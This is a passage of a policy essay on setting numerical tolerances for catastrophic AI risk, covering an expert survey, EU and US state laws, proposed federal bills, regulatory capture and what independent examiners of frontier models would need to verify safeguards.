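| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
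| Companies alone should set them for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts most favored panels of stakeholders to set thresholds, ahead of governments and companies acting together. They preferred accredited third parties to check whether a model has exceeded a threshold. Current practice is far from both preferences.

Respondents gave more support to cost-benefit analysis and expert opinion than to people's preferences as ways to justify a risk threshold. Research institutions came first among the groups that should contribute, and the public came last. Experts can say with authority how a threshold would work, but their preference for consulting experts is weak evidence about who should make a value judgement.

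Respondents who worked in business were neutral on average (−0.08) about basing capability thresholds on levels of risk, while the others mildly favoured it (0.70). They were also less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). Only about 25 respondents said they worked in business, and with 98 statements to compare, a few differences between the groups would appear by chance. Still, the direction is unsurprising, because a threshold tied to a stated level of risk leaves a company less freedom.

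Almost a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, the highest neutral share for any statement. A threshold can be verifiable without a number, since an outsider can check whether a model completes a well-described task. A risk tolerance without a number is much harder to check. One of the 45 participants in a public consultation run alongside the survey objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

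Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are a good tool, and that they never asked whether this is true. The answers they received also predate the 2026 incidents in which models attacked real systems.

### What current law requires

European rules come closest to requiring a stated tolerance. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to fulfil them. For each systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm from such models), a developer that signs the code must define and justify criteria for accepting the risk. The criteria must include measurable tiers based on the model's abilities, unless tiers don't suit that risk, and may also include estimates of the risk itself. The developer may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable by these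 criteria, with a safety margin for uncertainty.

The code therefore makes developers explain what they accept but leaves the choice of level to them. OpenAI's governance framework uses the code's term, "systemic risk acceptance determination", as a heading but gives no acceptable probability. METR (2025) has published a sample framework, drawn mainly from the code, that any developer may copy, but warns that it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could fill in every section and still take too much risk, unless European officials reject its justification.

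American states have focused on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. One aim is to gather evidence for later laws. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws with the same elements, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

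California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. Those amendments removed the clause closest to a risk tolerance, which barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.

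A definition of catastrophe gives the size of a harm but not its acceptable probability. Suppose one developer has a 1-in-100 chance each year of killing more than 50 people, and another has a 1-in-a-billion chance. Under SB 53, both must publish frameworks and report incidents, and the first developer doesn't break the law just by running the higher risk. The word "material" in the law may exclude the smallest risks, but it sets no upper limit.

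California could turn its definition of catastrophe into a tolerance by adding a clause that sets a maximum annual probability. HSE's limit for major industrial sites, 1 in 5,000 a year, starts at almost the same size of accident, so California could adopt that figure, or a stricter one, without changing the definition. Legislators would then have to defend the number, and a developer would have to show that its risk stays below it.

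Congress may also leave acceptable risk undefined. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan as *The Frontier Act* (2026), uses California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Under the bill, licensed private verifiers would assess whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Unless someone defines "acceptable", each verifier would have to make its own value judgement, and developers would have a reason to hire the most lenient one.

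### Senator Kelly's AI hazard levels

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, made the most direct attempt to borrow from nuclear and biological safety on 17 November 2026, when he unveiled a plan for federal oversight (Targeted News Service). In *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, Kelly (2026) complains that nuclear facilities have hazard categories with required safeguards while AI developers each write their own. He wants the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies to set a common scale of AI hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months.

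Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, as they already do at large banks and nuclear plants, with full access to facilities and models. Developers that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would face tests like those for new weapons. They could be liable for harm if they knowingly concealed serious risks.

The Department of Energy categorizes nuclear facilities mainly by how much radioactive material they hold. Under its 1992 standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 put a building in the lowest category, where an accident would do serious harm only nearby. A building with 900 grams moved into the middle category, where an accident could affect much of the site. The highest category is for facilities such as large reactors, which could endanger people beyond the fence. Later guidance raised the 8.4-gram threshold to 38.6 grams,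 based on newer assumptions about release and dose.

An AI scale could borrow several features from this system. Officials classify a building by what could happen if its safety equipment failed. If they classified AI models the same way, a developer couldn't lower a model's level by pointing to its filters. Companies would know in advance which safeguards each level requires, and level 3 would mean the same thing at every company. The scale could also borrow from biosafety levels, which depend on each experiment as well as the microbe.

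A risk scale for AI models couldn't use grams, as thresholds for nuclear material do, because a model's ability to help a novice has no such unit. A model can also move up the scale after release if someone connects it to better software. The scale could be checked against real incidents for cyberattacks, but hardly at all for biological attacks.

Kelly's plan also leaves out how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place. The nuclear system has figures for this. For example, if an accident without safeguards could expose someone at the site boundary to about 25 rem of radiation, the department expects the operator to consider its most reliable class of safety equipment. Kelly proposes stronger protection for riskier models, but he doesn't say how strong it must be or whether development must stop at some level of risk.

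The agencies could fill this gap when they write the scale. In an invented example, a model might be level 3 if, without safeguards, it would create at least a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The rule for level 3 could then require safeguards that bring the chance below 1 in 100,000, which means removing at least 99% of the risk. The estimates would be rough, but examiners would know what the safeguards had to achieve. Without such a figure, the levels would only be a common set of capability thresholds, though that would still be better than each company having its own.

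### Other American proposals

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles in October. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write measurable, risk-based standards and update them regularly. Developers couldn't release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. Cantwell also wants separate standards for open-source models. Her plan puts the burden of proof on the developer, but NIST would still have to decide how much risk the standards allow.

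Senate negotiators had taken a different approach in September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. They wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand explained negligence as failing to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it guards against multiplied by the harm's probability. Courts usually do this cost-benefit analysis after the accident, which works poorly for an epidemic because the company could never pay for the damage. The power to block a model deals with that problem if officials have a standard for using it.

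In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. The wait would give examiners time to work, but it would not set a tolerance, because someone would still have to decide which findings should extend it.

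By early December, members of Congress had turned some of these ideas into legislative text. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who sets the safety standard | Who tests or verifies |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government | Government evaluators inside companies |
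| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator, which must approve each release | Independent verification organisations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standard | Independent verification organisations |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is the only one that would let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, and the only one with a Republican sponsor. Its weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. In half that time, Anthropic went from rating the risk of automated research "very low" to declaring that the threshold for it had been met.

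None of the three would override stronger state laws. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* that a federal law should override them because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. A single tolerance makes more sense than fifty, since an epidemic wouldn't stop at a state border. But a federal law that replaced state rules without stating a tolerance would give up the states' evidence and set no limit on risk.

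### Regulatory capture and premature standards

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a term for a regulator serving the industry it supervises, according to Axios. A large developer might welcome strict rules because they burden its smaller competitors more. Compliance costs of $50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million.

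The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to apply the rules only to models above a certain level of danger, and to distrust detailed requirements that only the biggest companies can meet. It is a weaker reason to let companies set their own limits, because that gives them directly the control they would otherwise seek through capture. Amodei's proposal would also let officials stop Anthropic's own training runs, which suggests that it isn't meant only to hold back competitors.

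Capture can also happen without lobbying, because few people understand frontier models well and companies hire many of them. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer joined the California emergency office that receives incident reports under SB 53. These moves show that a regulator and the companies it supervises would often recruit from the same small group, though they don't cast doubt on the report.

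To guard against capture, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes in its August blueprint for federal rules that government examiners do the checking at first. Private verifiers would assist only once their market was robust enough to resist capture. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders that the government must set binding standards and that independent audits must be mandatory. They also asked Congress to let states go further. A written tolerance would also help guard against capture, because people could see if a regulator loosened its standard.

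Others object that standards would come too early. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* finds that the main requirements in a blueprint for federal rules depend on things that don't exist yet, including methods for evaluating severe risks, measures of loss of control, and a supply of certified assessors. The institute expects developing these to take several years. It worries most that Congress could override state laws at once, years before the federal substitute works.

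The objection is persuasive about detailed test standards, because Kelly's six months would be enough to publish a scale but probably not to show that its biological levels correspond to real danger. The objection applies much less to the tolerance, because Congress can decide what chance of an epidemic is too high before anyone can measure that chance well. Researchers would also learn from an early limit how precise their methods need to be. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* asks for institutions that can update standards as evidence arrives. Such updating suits tests, which soon become obsolete, but a tolerance should change only when people's values or the benefits at stake change, so that each awkward test result doesn't become a reason to relax it.

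### What an outside examiner would need to see

An examiner who receives only a published report can check whether its argument is coherent, but needs the evidence behind every part of the claim to check whether a model stays within a stated tolerance.

| Part of the claim | What the examiner needs |
|---|---|
| The limit | The harm, its size, the period and the probability in writing, with every earlier version |
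| The model's ability | The model without safeguards, all test results including failed runs, and enough computing power to try harder than the developer did |
| The risk estimate | Each factor with its range and source, in a form the examiner can recalculate |
| The safeguards | Logs, a list of every route to the model, and permission to attack them |
| Exposure | How many customers, employees and contractors can use the model, and for what |
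| The decision | Who approved it, who objected and which comparisons with competitors they relied on |

Safeguards take the most work to check because developers use several kinds at once. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) describes five current practices: removing dangerous material from training data, training the model to behave safely, monitoring its use, restricting access, and testing before release. An examiner who tests only the public version would miss a gap like the one at Anthropic, where contractors' use of the model went unfiltered for eleven months.

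Strong claims also need many tests. Suppose a developer says its safeguards stop 99.9% of serious attacks. If an examiner makes 100 independent attempts and all fail, the result supports a figure of only about 97%. Supporting 99.9% would take about 3,000 failed attempts. Few outside teams have the staff for that, so either examiners need automated attacks and time inside the company, or the developer should make a weaker claim.

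Some risks depend on how a company works internally, such as whether its staff monitor the agents they run. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, GovAI, September 2026) argues that assessors placed inside companies can examine such risks in more depth. Assessors who work with a developer's staff every day may come to share their outlook, so rotating them between companies would be a sensible precaution.

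Access is of little use if the examiner can't report freely, which is why Anthropic's right to veto METR's review was a weakness. It also matters who pays the examiner. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

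The lesson probably carries over to AI, but the Gujarat auditors had a legal limit and an instrument for measuring against it. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If developers choose and pay the auditors, and no one has stated a tolerance, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest as those in Gujarat, and there will be no limit that could reveal it.

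Examiners may have to keep some findings secret, since a full account of how a model could help an attacker would itself help attackers. They can still publish the limit, the range of the risk estimate and whether the whole range falls below the limit. People can't consent to a level of risk they haven't been told about. The government has not always been even that open. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that officials had finalised a voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it.
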